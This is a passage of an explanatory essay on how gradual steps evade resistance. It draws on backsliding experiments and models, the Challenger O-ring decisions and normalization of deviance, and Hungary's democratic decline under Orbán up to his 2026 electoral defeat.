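Other political scientists had given reasons to expect that a harsh start would help a leader. *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, by Grillo and Prato, models a leader who first decides whether to challenge democratic norms and then how far to go. Citizens dislike such challenges, but they also judge the leader against what they expected. An attack on the courts leads them to expect the worst. If the leader then backs down partway, the outcome is better than they feared, and they may support the leader out of relief.

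Take a citizen who has no view on the leader's policies and cares only about how far the attack goes, *d*, which is 0 if the leader respects the norms and 1 if the leader escalates fully. In a simplified version of their formula, the citizen's satisfaction is:

satisfaction = −*d* + *η* × (expected *d* − *d*)

The first term is the citizen's dislike of the attack itself. The second is relief or disappointment, weighted by *η*. Suppose *η* is 1 and the citizen, having seen the first challenge, expects *d* to be 0.6. A leader who retreats to 0.2 scores −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2. A leader who never attacked scores 0, because the citizen neither saw nor expected an attack. Full escalation scores −1 − 0.4 = −1.4. Citizens in the model support a leader whose score is at least zero, so the retreat can win over some who would narrowly have opposed a leader who left the courts alone.

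Citizens' expectations in the model are correct on average, but the tactic still works because citizens cannot tell in advance which leaders will retreat. Grillo and Prato cite the Italian party leader Matteo Salvini, who clashed with the country's president in 2018 over the choice of finance minister, shortly before becoming deputy prime minister. A less controversial candidate got the job. The president's approval rating held steady, which suggests that the public did not side with Salvini, but Salvini's rating rose by nine points during the clash.

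Among respondents who saw Yeung's falling-severity governor, 52% voted for recall before they saw a milder action. Each later action was milder than the one before, so the governor should have benefited from a similar effect, but 164 of the remaining 497 respondents voted for recall after the second action. If relief had an effect, it was too weak to keep that third from voting for recall.

Still, the experiment was not a close test of the model, and Yeung did not design it to be one. Salvini made one challenge and ended up with less than he had asked for. Yeung's governor never conceded anything and kept adding new offences that were slightly less bad. The worst of them scored only 68, so it may not have lowered anyone's expectations much. A leader who shocks the public and then visibly backs down may do better than this governor did.

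### Seeing a threat and voting on it

Voters can only object to an early step if they recognize it as a threat. In *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, Clayton (2022) tested whether Americans could recognize the threat in a "groundwork" action, one that makes a later seizure of power possible. The first of two experiments had 2,914 participants. One group read that a party had passed a law letting the state legislature review vote counting and reject election results. A second group read the same story and its sequel, in which the party lost the next election, alleged fraud on very little evidence, and used the law to reject the result. A control group read about an action that posed no threat to democracy.

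Of those who read only about the groundwork, 64.8% saw a threat to democracy, compared with 75.1% of those who read about the power grab and 43.8% of the control group. So the law alone raised alarm about two-thirds as much as the whole story did. Most people could see the danger early, but 44.5% supported the groundwork, and about a third supported the power grab.

A reassuring explanation made a larger difference. In Clayton's second experiment, with 2,694 people, 68% of those who read about the law with no explanation considered it a threat. That figure fell to 53% when a politician said the law would protect democracy by preventing fraud, and to 55% when the politician said it would protect voting rights. Support for the law rose from 34% to 49% with the fraud explanation and to 43% with the voting rights one. Support was also 32 to 42 percentage points higher when people's own party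 had passed the law. Of the four conditions for disapproval to work, judging the change bad seems to have been a bigger obstacle here than noticing it. Each person read only one version of the story, so Clayton could not tell whether those who accepted the groundwork would have turned against the party later.

People who judge an action bad may not vote accordingly. Jacob (2025), in *Citizens as a democratic safeguard?*, ran an experiment in Poland in which voters could abandon an undemocratic leader of their own party for a challenger from another party. Voters disapproved of the leader's conduct but generally did not change their vote. Yeung made defection easier by leaving out the opponent, so a Republican could vote to remove a Republican governor without voting for a Democrat.

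This may be why Yeung's respondents seem so much readier to act than voters in many earlier experiments, which usually asked people to choose between two candidates. Voters in those experiments often supported an undemocratic candidate who shared their party or policy views. A public that disapproves may therefore need an acceptable alternative, or a way to remove a leader without choosing the successor. Nineteen American states allow recall elections, but few recalls have succeeded. Disapproval can also take more than one election to have an effect. Yeung notes that Polish voters did not punish President Andrzej Duda in 2020, but turned out in record numbers at the next parliamentary election and removed his allies in the Law and Justice party from government.

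### Fifteen months in one sitting

Yeung's respondents read about fifteen months of fictional politics in a single survey, so they had no time to forget the first offence before the sixth, or to grow up under the governor and come to see such conduct as normal. The tweets about cold weather suggested that people's sense of what is normal takes years to change, so an experiment this short could hardly have detected such a change. The experiment shows that people can add up small offences when somebody lists them in order. Yeung argues that a real governor's opponents would list them for voters during a campaign, which is plausible where the opponents can reach the public.

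The survey also didn't include quiet months, when a governor opens bridges and the newspapers cover other subjects. Respondents also had no chance to tire of the subject. Someone who has heard every week for three years that democracy is in danger may stop listening, and a warning about even a serious offence in the fourth year will then have little effect.

Yeung's experiment also left out propaganda. It described every action in neutral language so that the wording wouldn't skew the comparison, whereas a real governor would say that the election commission was corrupt and that the new arrangements would make voting fairer. In Clayton's experiment, a short statement from one politician lowered the share of people who saw a threat by 13 to 15 percentage points. A governor with friendly television stations could repeat such a message every day. Opponents could also answer it, but Clayton's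 respondents heard no reply.

Finally, the governor in the experiment could not interfere with the recall vote, so respondents had the same power to remove the governor after the sixth action as after the first. A real leader can use the early steps to make removal harder, and in a model by the political scientists Luo and Przeworski, citizens can recognize an autocrat only when it is too late to vote him out. The delay caused by a mild start then matters much more. After two mild steps, 54% of Yeung's respondents had still not voted for recall. A governor who took over the election commission while they waited might never have had to face a fair vote.

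## The Challenger launch: how engineers came to accept a known fault

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for more than four years that gas was damaging the seals in such joints. Unlike the people in survey experiments, their engineers had expert knowledge, and lives depended on their work. The shuttle kept flying even though they inspected the seals after almost every flight and measured the damage.

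### Two rubber rings

Each booster case was a stack of steel segments. At the field joints, which crews assembled at the launch site, two rubber loops called O-rings had to keep the burning gas inside. Similar rings sealed the joint with the nozzle. When the motor lit, pressure would push the primary ring into the gap, and the secondary ring was a backup. A layer of putty shielded both from the heat. According to the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither organization expected hot gas to touch the rings. The original standard therefore allowed no damage to the rings.

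Some engineers doubted the design before any shuttle flew. In a 1977 pressure test, the metal parts of a joint bent apart, widening the gap the rings had to fill. Thiokol did not expect this to cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply to either.

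In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had bent. It reclassified the joint as a part with no reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983. Several managers still believed the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases and kept citing it as a reason to fly.

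### From "acceptable" to "no anomalies"

Before each launch, a series of reviews considered what had gone wrong on earlier flights, starting with the contractor and ending at NASA headquarters. The Rogers Commission compared the damage with what the reviewers heard about it. These are the main steps:

| Launch | Flight | Joint temperature | Deepest erosion, in thousandths of an inch | Description in later flight reviews |
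|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | STS-2 | 70 °F | 53 (field joint) | not mentioned until 1984 |
| February 1984 | 41-B | 57 °F | 40 (field joint) | "acceptable" |
| August 1984 | 41-D | 70 °F | 46 (nozzle joint) | "allowable" |
| January 1985 | 51-C | 53 °F | 38 (field joint) | "acceptable risk" |
| April 1985 | 51-B | 75 °F | 171 (nozzle joint) | "closed" |
| August 1985 | 51-I | 76 °F | 64 (nozzle joint) | "within experience base" |
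| November 1985 | 61-B | 76 °F | 39 (nozzle joint) | no anomalies |

Flight 41-B prompted the first detailed assessment. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas through a hole in the putty could remove at most 90 thousandths of an inch from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 95 thousandths cut away still sealed at three times the motor's pressure. The reviewers had a margin of under 6%, and on that basis they accepted some erosion on future flights, up to a limit, although the earlier expectation had been no erosion at all.

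Flight 51-B exceeded that limit. When engineers took its nozzle joint apart in June 1985, they found that the primary ring had lost 171 thousandths of an inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had probably never sealed. The secondary ring had held, but gas had eroded it too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal designation for a problem that had to be fixed or explained before the shuttle flew again. He then waived it for each of the next six flights.

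The engineers explained that the limit of 90 applied only to a ring that sealed, and this one had not. Before launch, technicians tested the rings with compressed air. The test on this joint had used 100 pounds per square inch, which the putty could hold by itself, so a faulty ring could pass. NASA would now test nozzle joints at 200. But air at higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. Nozzle seals were damaged on 12% of flights at the lowest test pressure and on 88% at the highest. Both organizations knew about this side effect and accepted it to be sure that the rings were sound. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, told Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joints was suspect as well.

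After 51-B, the 64 thousandths found in August looked modest. NASA's baseline moved because each safe landing made the latest damage a precedent, and NASA no longer treated further damage within that range as news. Unlike the bus passengers, who forget how long the journey used to take, NASA had records going back to the first flight.

The physicist Richard Feynman, another commissioner, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. The shuttle had made 24 successful flights before Challenger's last. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 risk of disaster, the chance of 24 successes would still have been (24/25)²⁴, or about 38%, so nobody could tell from that record whether the shuttle was safe or very dangerous.

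### Normalization of deviance

The best-known account of how this happened comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* popularized the term "normalization of deviance", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A group normalizes deviance when it comes to treat a departure from its own safety standard as acceptable because no disaster has followed. In the case of the O-rings, the process went round in four steps:

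1. Engineers found something the design had not predicted, such as the burnt rubber on 41-B.
2. They analysed it, identified a likely cause (holes in the putty) and estimated how bad it could get.
3. A formal review accepted the risk and approved the next flight.
4. The shuttle came back safely, and engineers judged the next finding against the level of damage they had just accepted.

*System Effects*, a later chapter by Vaughan that also covers the Columbia accident, explains why the engineers' conclusions seemed sensible at the time. Some signals were mixed. After the erosion on 41-D, the next two flights returned with undamaged rings, which suggested that the problem was under control. Other signals were weak because they came from circumstances that nobody expected to recur. Thiokol partly blamed the cold for the soot on 51-C, but described the weather as the worst temperature change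 in Florida's history. By late 1985 damage had become routine, and the engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

In Vaughan's account, pressure to keep to the launch schedule also mattered. NASA stopped flights for plainly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying when the danger was ambiguous. Senior officials could not easily correct this because they depended on the project engineers for information. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that the organization's layers hid how serious a problem was even if nobody was trying to. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page briefing on O-ring damage included a warning that cold made leaks more likely. By the time it reached the headquarters review, it had been cut to a single page that did not mention temperature.

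Most of this took place within the rules. Engineers filed reports, review boards met, and the proper officials signed the waivers. Someone looking for a violation would have found mostly approvals, and Vaughan argues that the paperwork reassured people, who believed they had done all they could by following every procedure. But NASA's procedures also required Marshall to tell the shuttle program's senior managers about a launch constraint, and it did not. Then, five days before the launch, a mistaken entry in Marshall's tracking system marked the problem as closed. The people who might have objected to these lapses could not see them. Other writers have since applied the idea outside spaceflight, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI companies.

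### The engineers who objected

Several people at Thiokol had not got used to the damage. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, warned the company's vice president of engineering that if a field joint failed as 51-B's nozzle joint had, the backup might not work and the crew could die. Thiokol announced a task force three weeks later. On 1 October Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that other departments were obstructing the work. He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, and he told the Commission that he had said so, but "not to the right people".

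The objectors disagreed with their managers about urgency more than about whether to fly. An August 1985 briefing to NASA headquarters called for faster work on the seals but said it was safe to keep flying. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, meaning conditions like those of earlier flights. This supports Vaughan, because even the most determined critic of the seals had accepted a standard based on past experience.

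On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Ebeling learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall far below freezing overnight. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53 °F (12 °C), on 51-C, which also had the worst leakage of soot past the primary rings. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. In a Thiokol bench test, a ring at 100 °F stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. That evening, on a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53 °F.

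### The flights left out of the comparison

Somebody on the line pointed out that flight 61-A had also leaked soot, at 75 °F. Boisjoly answered that 51-C had leaked much more, but he could not put a number on the effect of temperature. According to the Rogers Commission, managers that night compared temperatures only for flights with ring damage. Neither organization analysed the full flight history, including the launches without damage.

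The Commission's list of flights allows the missing comparison. The table counts erosion, soot or heat damage in the field joints. It leaves out one flight, launched at 80 °F, because its boosters sank.

| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59 °F | 3 | 0 |
| 60–65 °F | 1 | 0 |
| 66–69 °F | 0 | 6 |
| 70–75 °F | 3 | 5 |
| 76–81 °F | 0 | 5 |

All four flights below 66 °F had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. Seeing this difference requires the last column, because the middle column alone shows three damaged flights in the fifties and three in the seventies, as if temperature hardly mattered. If damage had struck 7 of the 23 flights at random, the chance of its hitting all four of the coldest would have been 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 1 in 250. One of the cold flights had taken place only two weeks earlier, but without it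 the count would still have been three out of three.

Cold flights still had more damage when compared only with warm flights that had undergone the same stronger leak test. NASA had raised the test pressure for field joints to 200 pounds per square inch before all four cold flights. Among the 15 flights tested at that pressure, field joints were damaged on all four cold ones and only two of the eleven warm ones. The relation is harder to see if nozzle joints are included, because ten of the 19 warm flights had damage in one kind of joint or the other, and the worst erosion came at 75 °F. To see it, an engineer would have needed to separate the two kinds of joint and add back the undamaged flights.

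Even the full comparison could not have shown exactly what would happen at 31 °F (−1 °C), the temperature the Commission gives for Challenger's joints, because no shuttle had flown within 20 °F of it. But the comparison would have given Boisjoly the numbers people kept asking him for.

### Proving that it was unsafe

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but that he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that the company was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 successful launches without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April for warm enough weather. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went on arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then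 told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers decided to recommend launching.

Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not, because nobody had flight data below 53 °F. The change in the burden of proof was decisive because the same lack of data would have been a reason to wait if Thiokol had still had to prove that the launch was safe.

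The choice of 53 °F also weakened their case, because it was only the temperature of the coldest flight so far, which the shuttle had survived. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued separately that the motor was qualified only for 40 to 90 °F. He could not see how NASA could accept a launch below that fixed baseline. Mulloy replied that the range applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55 °F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much fuel would barely cool even after hours in extreme cold, however cold the rings became.

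When the conference resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. The next morning William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two sides had settled it. He told the Commission he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, and its chairman noted that Hardy had testified to the same thing. The engineers had met the first two of the four conditions for disapproval to work, because they noticed the danger and judged it unacceptable. But people with the power to stop the launch did not know how many engineers objected.

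### The managers or the system

Other accounts put more weight than Vaughan's on the people involved. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, the leading explanation among social scientists until 1996 was groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts. The Commission mainly blamed managers for poor judgement and for failing to pass on warnings. Vaughan replies that NASA moved or retired the responsible managers and still had a second accident of the same kind, so the causes must lie in how the organization worked.

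This reply does not answer every objection. Vaughan argues that individuals did not keep secrets, since everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem. But the chief of the astronaut office called it "the secret seal", and NASA's chief engineer said he would have insisted on a redesign in 1982 had he known that the joint lacked a backup. Structural secrecy may explain their ignorance, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the last night, when Marshall's managers heard the objections themselves and did not tell their superiors in the launch chain. Mulloy argued that no launch rule had been broken and that problems of this kind belonged at his level. Vaughan's theory roughly predicts that he would think so, but the managers still chose not to pass the objections on.

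The evidence for the theory also comes largely from disasters. Shuttles came back from every mission with some anomalies, and engineers could not have kept the shuttles flying if they had grounded the fleet for each one. Vaughan acknowledges that researchers know less about organizations that began to drift from their standards and then returned to them. Without those cases, nobody can say how often accepting a small departure ends badly.

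On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and pierced the heat shield. Most missions had shed foam, and debris had damaged the shuttle on every mission, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, or CAIB. Managers believed that foam could not seriously hurt the shuttle, and during the last flight they held to that belief despite engineers' concerns. NASA had made real changes after Challenger, including better records of anomalies and a new safety office. But the office never got the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended, and budget cuts later reduced the safety staff. Those reforms came before Vaughan's book, so Columbia is a poor test of whether understanding normalization can prevent it, though it suggests that remembering a disaster is not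 enough. The foam had also raised less alarm than the O-rings. NASA had treated heat shield damage as a maintenance matter since before the first launch, and Vaughan found no trail of worried memos about it. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board had "no confidence" that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. The board called for an independent engineering authority.

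## Hungary from 2010 to 2026: democratic checks removed by stages

Hungary's elected government chose each step in removing democratic checks, whereas nobody at NASA set out to weaken the shuttle's safety standards. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won 53% of the vote and 263 of the 386 seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution without any other party's support. The Socialists had governed for eight years, and many voters had not forgiven the party's former prime minister for admitting, in a speech leaked in 2006, that the government had lied about the economy.

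Over the next sixteen years, Orbán's governments weakened most of the institutions that could check them. In *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024) avoid calling such cases "erosion" because the word suggests a process that nobody is directing.

### The main steps

The government gave a reason for every change, and most changes met some opposition. Two reports by observers of the 2026 election describe many of the later changes. ODIHR, Europe's main election-monitoring office, issued the *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), and Hispán wrote *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026) for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly.

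| Date | Change | Government's reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Media laws set up a Media Council, and the Fidesz majority chose its members for nine years | The old law was out of date and coverage should be balanced | Some papers printed blank front pages; the government amended parts of the laws after the European Commission objected |
| 2011 | Governing parties passed a new constitution on their own | The old one dated from 1949, under communism | Socialist and green members boycotted the vote; tens of thousands protested in January 2012 |
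| 2011 | Parliament cut judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 and enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 members to 15 | Judges should retire at the same age as other people | Hungarian and EU courts ruled against the early retirements in 2012, but many judges did not return to their old posts |
| 2011 | An election law cut parliament to 199 seats, ended second-round voting and redrew the constituencies | Parliament was too large, and constituencies had become unequal in size | Opposition parties objected, then began forming alliances |
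| 2013 | An amendment wrote into the constitution several rules that the Constitutional Court had struck down | The changes were mostly technical | Thousands protested in Budapest |
| 2017 | One law threatened to close the Central European University; another made groups with foreign funding register | Foreign universities should obey the same rules as others, and the public should know who pays campaigners | Tens of thousands marched; the EU's top court ruled against both laws in 2020 |
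| 2018 | Owners friendly to the government gave over 400 media outlets to one foundation, without a competition review | The merger was of national strategic importance | Press freedom groups objected |
| 2020–2022 | The government took powers to rule by decree, first over the pandemic and then over the war in Ukraine | Emergencies require speed | Opposition parties and European institutions objected |
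| 2023 | Parliament passed a law creating a Sovereignty Protection Office to look into foreign influence on politics | Elections needed protection from foreign interference | The European Commission took Hungary to court |
| 2024 | Parliament redrew over a third of the constituencies | The population had moved | European legal experts criticized the lack of public debate |

Hungarians noticed many of these steps, so a failure to see slow change doesn't fully explain what happened. They could also make the government retreat. In October 2014 it proposed a tax on internet traffic of 150 forints, or about 60 US cents, per gigabyte. Tens of thousands marched in Budapest on two evenings that month, and Orbán dropped the tax before November. It was much easier for people to work out what the tax would cost them than what they would lose if a judge retired at 62.

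The government's reasons were also partly true. Parliament had been large for a small country, and the old constituencies were unequal. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele has called the result a "Frankenstate", because its designers took rules that worked acceptably in various democracies and combined them into something much worse. A critic who attacked one rule would hear that another European country had it too. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, a study of sixteen countries, Haggard and Kaufman conclude that incremental abuses of power divide and disorient the opposition.

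Elections gave voters a regular chance to object to all the changes at once. Fidesz's share of the vote fell to 44.9% in 2014, but it still took 133 of the 199 seats, the exact minimum for a two-thirds majority. It won 133 seats again in 2018, with 49.3% of the vote, and 135 in 2022, with 54.1%, according to the official results. Most voters chose other parties in 2014 and 2018. Under the new electoral law, 106 seats went to the candidates who came first in their constituencies, which rewarded the largest party when its opponents were divided. The election results therefore do not show that most Hungarians accepted the changes, although Fidesz kept a great deal of support.

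### The total since 2010

Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries' political freedom, publishes an index called *Nations in Transit*. Experts score elections, courts, media, civil society and other areas, and the average runs from 1 to 7, with 7 the most democratic. Until 2020 the scale was reversed, so earlier scores are converted here. Each edition covers the previous year, so the 2010 edition describes Hungary just before Orbán returned to power.

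| Edition | Score | Fall since the 2010 edition | Fall since the edition four years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5.61 | – | – |
| 2012 | 5.14 | 0.47 | – |
| 2014 | 5.04 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 4.71 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 2018 | 4.29 | 1.32 | 0.75 |
| 2020 | 3.96 | 1.65 | 0.75 |

The score never fell by more than 0.25 in a single year. Someone who compared the country with how it was at the previous election, four years earlier, would have seen a fall of at most 0.75, less than half the total decline by 2020. Freedom House stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy that year.

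Researchers dispute such indices because they depend on experts' judgement. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that experts may have become more pessimistic, since more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, show little worldwide decline. In an interview published as Gultasli's *Professor Przeworski*, Adam Przeworski, a leading theorist of democracy, also denies that there is a worldwide crisis. Both arguments are about global trends, and Hungary's new laws are a matter of public record, but people can still disagree about what the country had become. The European Parliament called it an "electoral autocracy". Przeworski defines democracy as a system in which people can choose and remove governments through elections, and Hungary turned out to meet that definition in 2026.

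### Why voters may accept each step

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, use a model of democratic backsliding to ask how a government can gradually bring about a catastrophe without the people it will hurt reacting in time. In the model, a leader faces a new challenger at each election, and challengers vary in quality. The leader can use each term to gain an unfair advantage, which makes him more likely to stay in office after voters have turned against him. The advantage starts at zero and never shrinks. Voters in the model value democracy only because it lets them replace a leader with a better one.

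In a made-up example, voters get 6 points of satisfaction per term from the present leader and would get 4 from today's challenger. A challenger worth 10 points will run in half of future elections, and nobody better than the present leader will run in the other half. Suppose the leader takes a step that gives him a 10% chance of staying in office after losing an election. Voters who want the better challenger will sometimes be stuck with the leader, which lowers their satisfaction by an average of 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 points per term, or 1 point over five terms. If they voted him out today, they would lose 2 points, because today's challenger is worse. A voter who weighs this step by itself will therefore keep him.

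Four more steps of the same size bring the expected loss to 5 points over five terms, more than the 2 points a voter would have lost by removing him. But by then he stays in office after half of the elections he loses. A voter who never added up the steps would have rejected them if they had all come at once at the start.

The voters in Luo and Przeworski's model are more farsighted than this. They expect the leader to take further steps, and they may still keep him. If a better challenger would appear in only one election in twenty, they would lose 0.05 × 1 × 4 = 0.2 points per term by giving the leader complete security. Over five terms they would lose 1 point, which is less than the 2 points they would lose by replacing him now. They knowingly give up the power to remove him because they do not expect to need it.

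Backsliding can also happen when voters dislike the leader so much that they oppose him whatever he does. He then has no reason to behave well, since only manipulation can keep him in office. In an earlier version, Luo and Przeworski called this path "polarization" and the first one "populism". Democracy is safe between these extremes, when voters find the opposition neither very attractive nor very unattractive. The leader can then hope to win fairly, and voters are willing to punish him if he cheats. Even so, voters must sometimes let a popular leader gain a little security in office.

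Hungary from 2010 to 2022 fits the first path fairly well, with a popular leader and a weak, divided opposition. We cannot tell from the model how many Fidesz voters knew what they were accepting. Some probably believed the government's reasons, like the many Americans in survey experiments who believed a politician's defense of an undemocratic law. By 2025 Orbán faced a much stronger challenger, and that June his government abolished limits on campaign spending, which fits the second path better.

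### Agreeing on when to resist

The model treats the electorate as a single actor, but people who want to resist a government between elections must act together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, describes this as a coordination problem. Suppose a leader will back down only if two groups of citizens both resist. Each group loses 1 point if it resists and gains 3 points if the leader backs down. A group therefore expects to gain by resisting only if it thinks the chance that the other will join is above one in three. Even if both groups want to stop the leader, they may stay at home because each expects the other to do so.

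A clear rule helps the two groups act together. If everyone knows that a leader must never cancel an election, then when a leader cancels one, each group knows that the other has seen the same violation. A new retirement age for judges is less clear, because one group may see an attack on the courts where the other sees a pension reform. A leader can also favour one group at the other's expense, which gives the favoured group little reason to help the other.

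Ambiguous acts may also do lasting damage. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, considers acts that follow democracy's rules but that many citizens suspect of breaking them. Some people protest and others don't. The protesters conclude that the others would excuse anything done by the party they support, and the others conclude that the protesters would object to anything. Neither side then expects much help from the other against a real abuse. European courts found that several of Hungary's laws did break the rules, but the rulings often came years later, when people had already taken sides.

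In South Korea, by contrast, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition of activities against the state. The army banned all political activity, including parliament's. Crowds gathered outside the National Assembly, and some of its members climbed the fence to get past the police. About two and a half hours after the announcement, the 190 of 300 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Assembly impeached him eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

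Soldiers at parliament were an obvious threat, and everyone watching knew that others were watching too. Besides the speed of events, South Korea also differed from Hungary in having a legislature ready to overrule the president. The constitution obliges the president to end martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, and Yoon's opponents already had that majority. Many older Koreans also remembered 1980, when soldiers killed protesters in Gwangju under martial law. In Hungary, Orbán's party controlled parliament, so even a public as alarmed as South Korea's would have had no chamber ready to overrule him. Open assaults of this kind have become rarer worldwide and subtler methods more common, as Bermeo (2016) noted in *On Democratic Backsliding*.

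### April 2026

On 12 April 2026 Hungarians voted Orbán out after sixteen years in office. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53.2% of the list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz won 38.6% and 52 seats, according to the official results that Hispán reports. Turnout was a record 79.6%. Orbán conceded that night.

The contest had not been fair. ODIHR found that voters had a genuine choice and candidates could campaign freely, but that the governing party benefited from public money, state advertising and biased news coverage. On the main public television channel, the government and Fidesz together received about 65% of the airtime in political news, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. Tisza received 29%, mostly in a negative tone.

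An electoral rule that had helped Orbán helped Tisza in 2026. The candidate who comes first in a constituency wins its seat, and Tisza came first in 96 of the 106 constituencies, so it won 71% of the seats with 53% of the vote. Another rule, called winner compensation, gives a winning party extra list votes for the margins by which its candidates win. The Hungarian think tank Political Capital calculated that Tisza would have won two-thirds of the seats even without this rule (Daily News Hungary, *Hungary election 2026*, 2026). In Luo and Przeworski's model, the leader's accumulated advantage always helps him, but some of Orbán's advantages helped him only while Fidesz was the largest party.

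### Why Orbán lost when he did

Objection to the backsliding cannot by itself explain the timing. The government had taken most of the steps by 2022, yet Fidesz won a larger share of the vote that year than in 2010, so something else must have changed in the next four years.

The economy turned voters against the government. Hispán points to stagnation, exceptionally high inflation, falling living standards and worsening public services. Annual inflation passed 25% in early 2023, the highest in the European Union. Pro-government television stations could shape what people thought about Brussels or Ukraine, but shoppers saw the price of bread for themselves. Some of the economic trouble came from the backsliding itself. In 2022 the EU suspended part of Hungary's funding over the rule of law, so voters who had never worried about the courts may have begun to feel the economic effects of weakening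 them. It is hard to say how much of the stagnation this explains.

In February 2024 a news site revealed that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up the sexual abuse of children at a state home. Novák resigned within days, as did Judit Varga, who had countersigned the pardon as justice minister and was due to lead Fidesz's campaign in the European elections. Tens of thousands of people then joined a protest called by online personalities rather than opposition parties. The scandal was a focal event, meaning a visible event with a date that lets many people see at once that others are alarmed too. Fidesz had presented itself as the defender of children and families, and hardly anyone was willing to defend the pardon.

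The scandal also led Magyar, Varga's former husband, to turn publicly against the government that same week, and he became Orbán's most dangerous opponent. Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) describes him as a former Fidesz insider. Four months after his break with the government, his party, Tisza, won almost 30% of the vote in the European elections. But the scandal concerned a pardon and had no direct connection to the courts or the media, and the national election was still two years away. It therefore explains the start of Magyar's challenge better than the size of his victory.

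Organization mattered as well, though unity alone was not enough. Opposition parties ran as a single alliance in 2022 and lost by about 20 percentage points. In 2026 several of them stayed off the ballot to help Tisza, leaving five national lists, the fewest since 1990. Magyar toured the country, and his videos spread widely online. A study of almost 900 political accounts found that Fidesz politicians posted far more than Tisza's candidates but attracted fewer reactions. Magyar's past may have helped too, because a disappointed Fidesz voter could support him without joining the old left. In the Polish experiment described earlier, voters who disapproved of their own leader generally refused to switch to another party.

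Fidesz's list vote fell from about 3.06 million in 2022 to just over 2.4 million in 2026, while Tisza received almost 3.4 million, around 1.45 million more than the opposition alliance had won in 2022. Fidesz's net loss was therefore less than half the opposition's gain. Much of the rest probably came from people who had not voted in 2022, since turnout rose by about ten points. These totals cannot show how individual voters switched, or why.

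Corruption linked many of the complaints. Tisza promised to restore public services, fight corruption and free the state from party control, and presented these as a single task. A voter angry about a crumbling hospital could blame officials who had escaped scrutiny, so it is difficult to separate objection to the backsliding from objection to its practical effects. Most likely, hard times made people willing to vote for change, and the scandal and Magyar's campaign gave them someone to vote for. Many Hungarians had objected to the backsliding all along but had lacked enough allies to win.

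### What was costly to undo

A narrower victory for Tisza might have changed much less, because Fidesz had written many rules into laws that only a two-thirds majority can alter and had given its appointees long terms. The elected members of the National Election Commission, for example, could expect to stay until September 2031. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have governed with 132 but could not have changed these laws on its own, and voters would have lacked the power that an ordinary election is supposed to give them.

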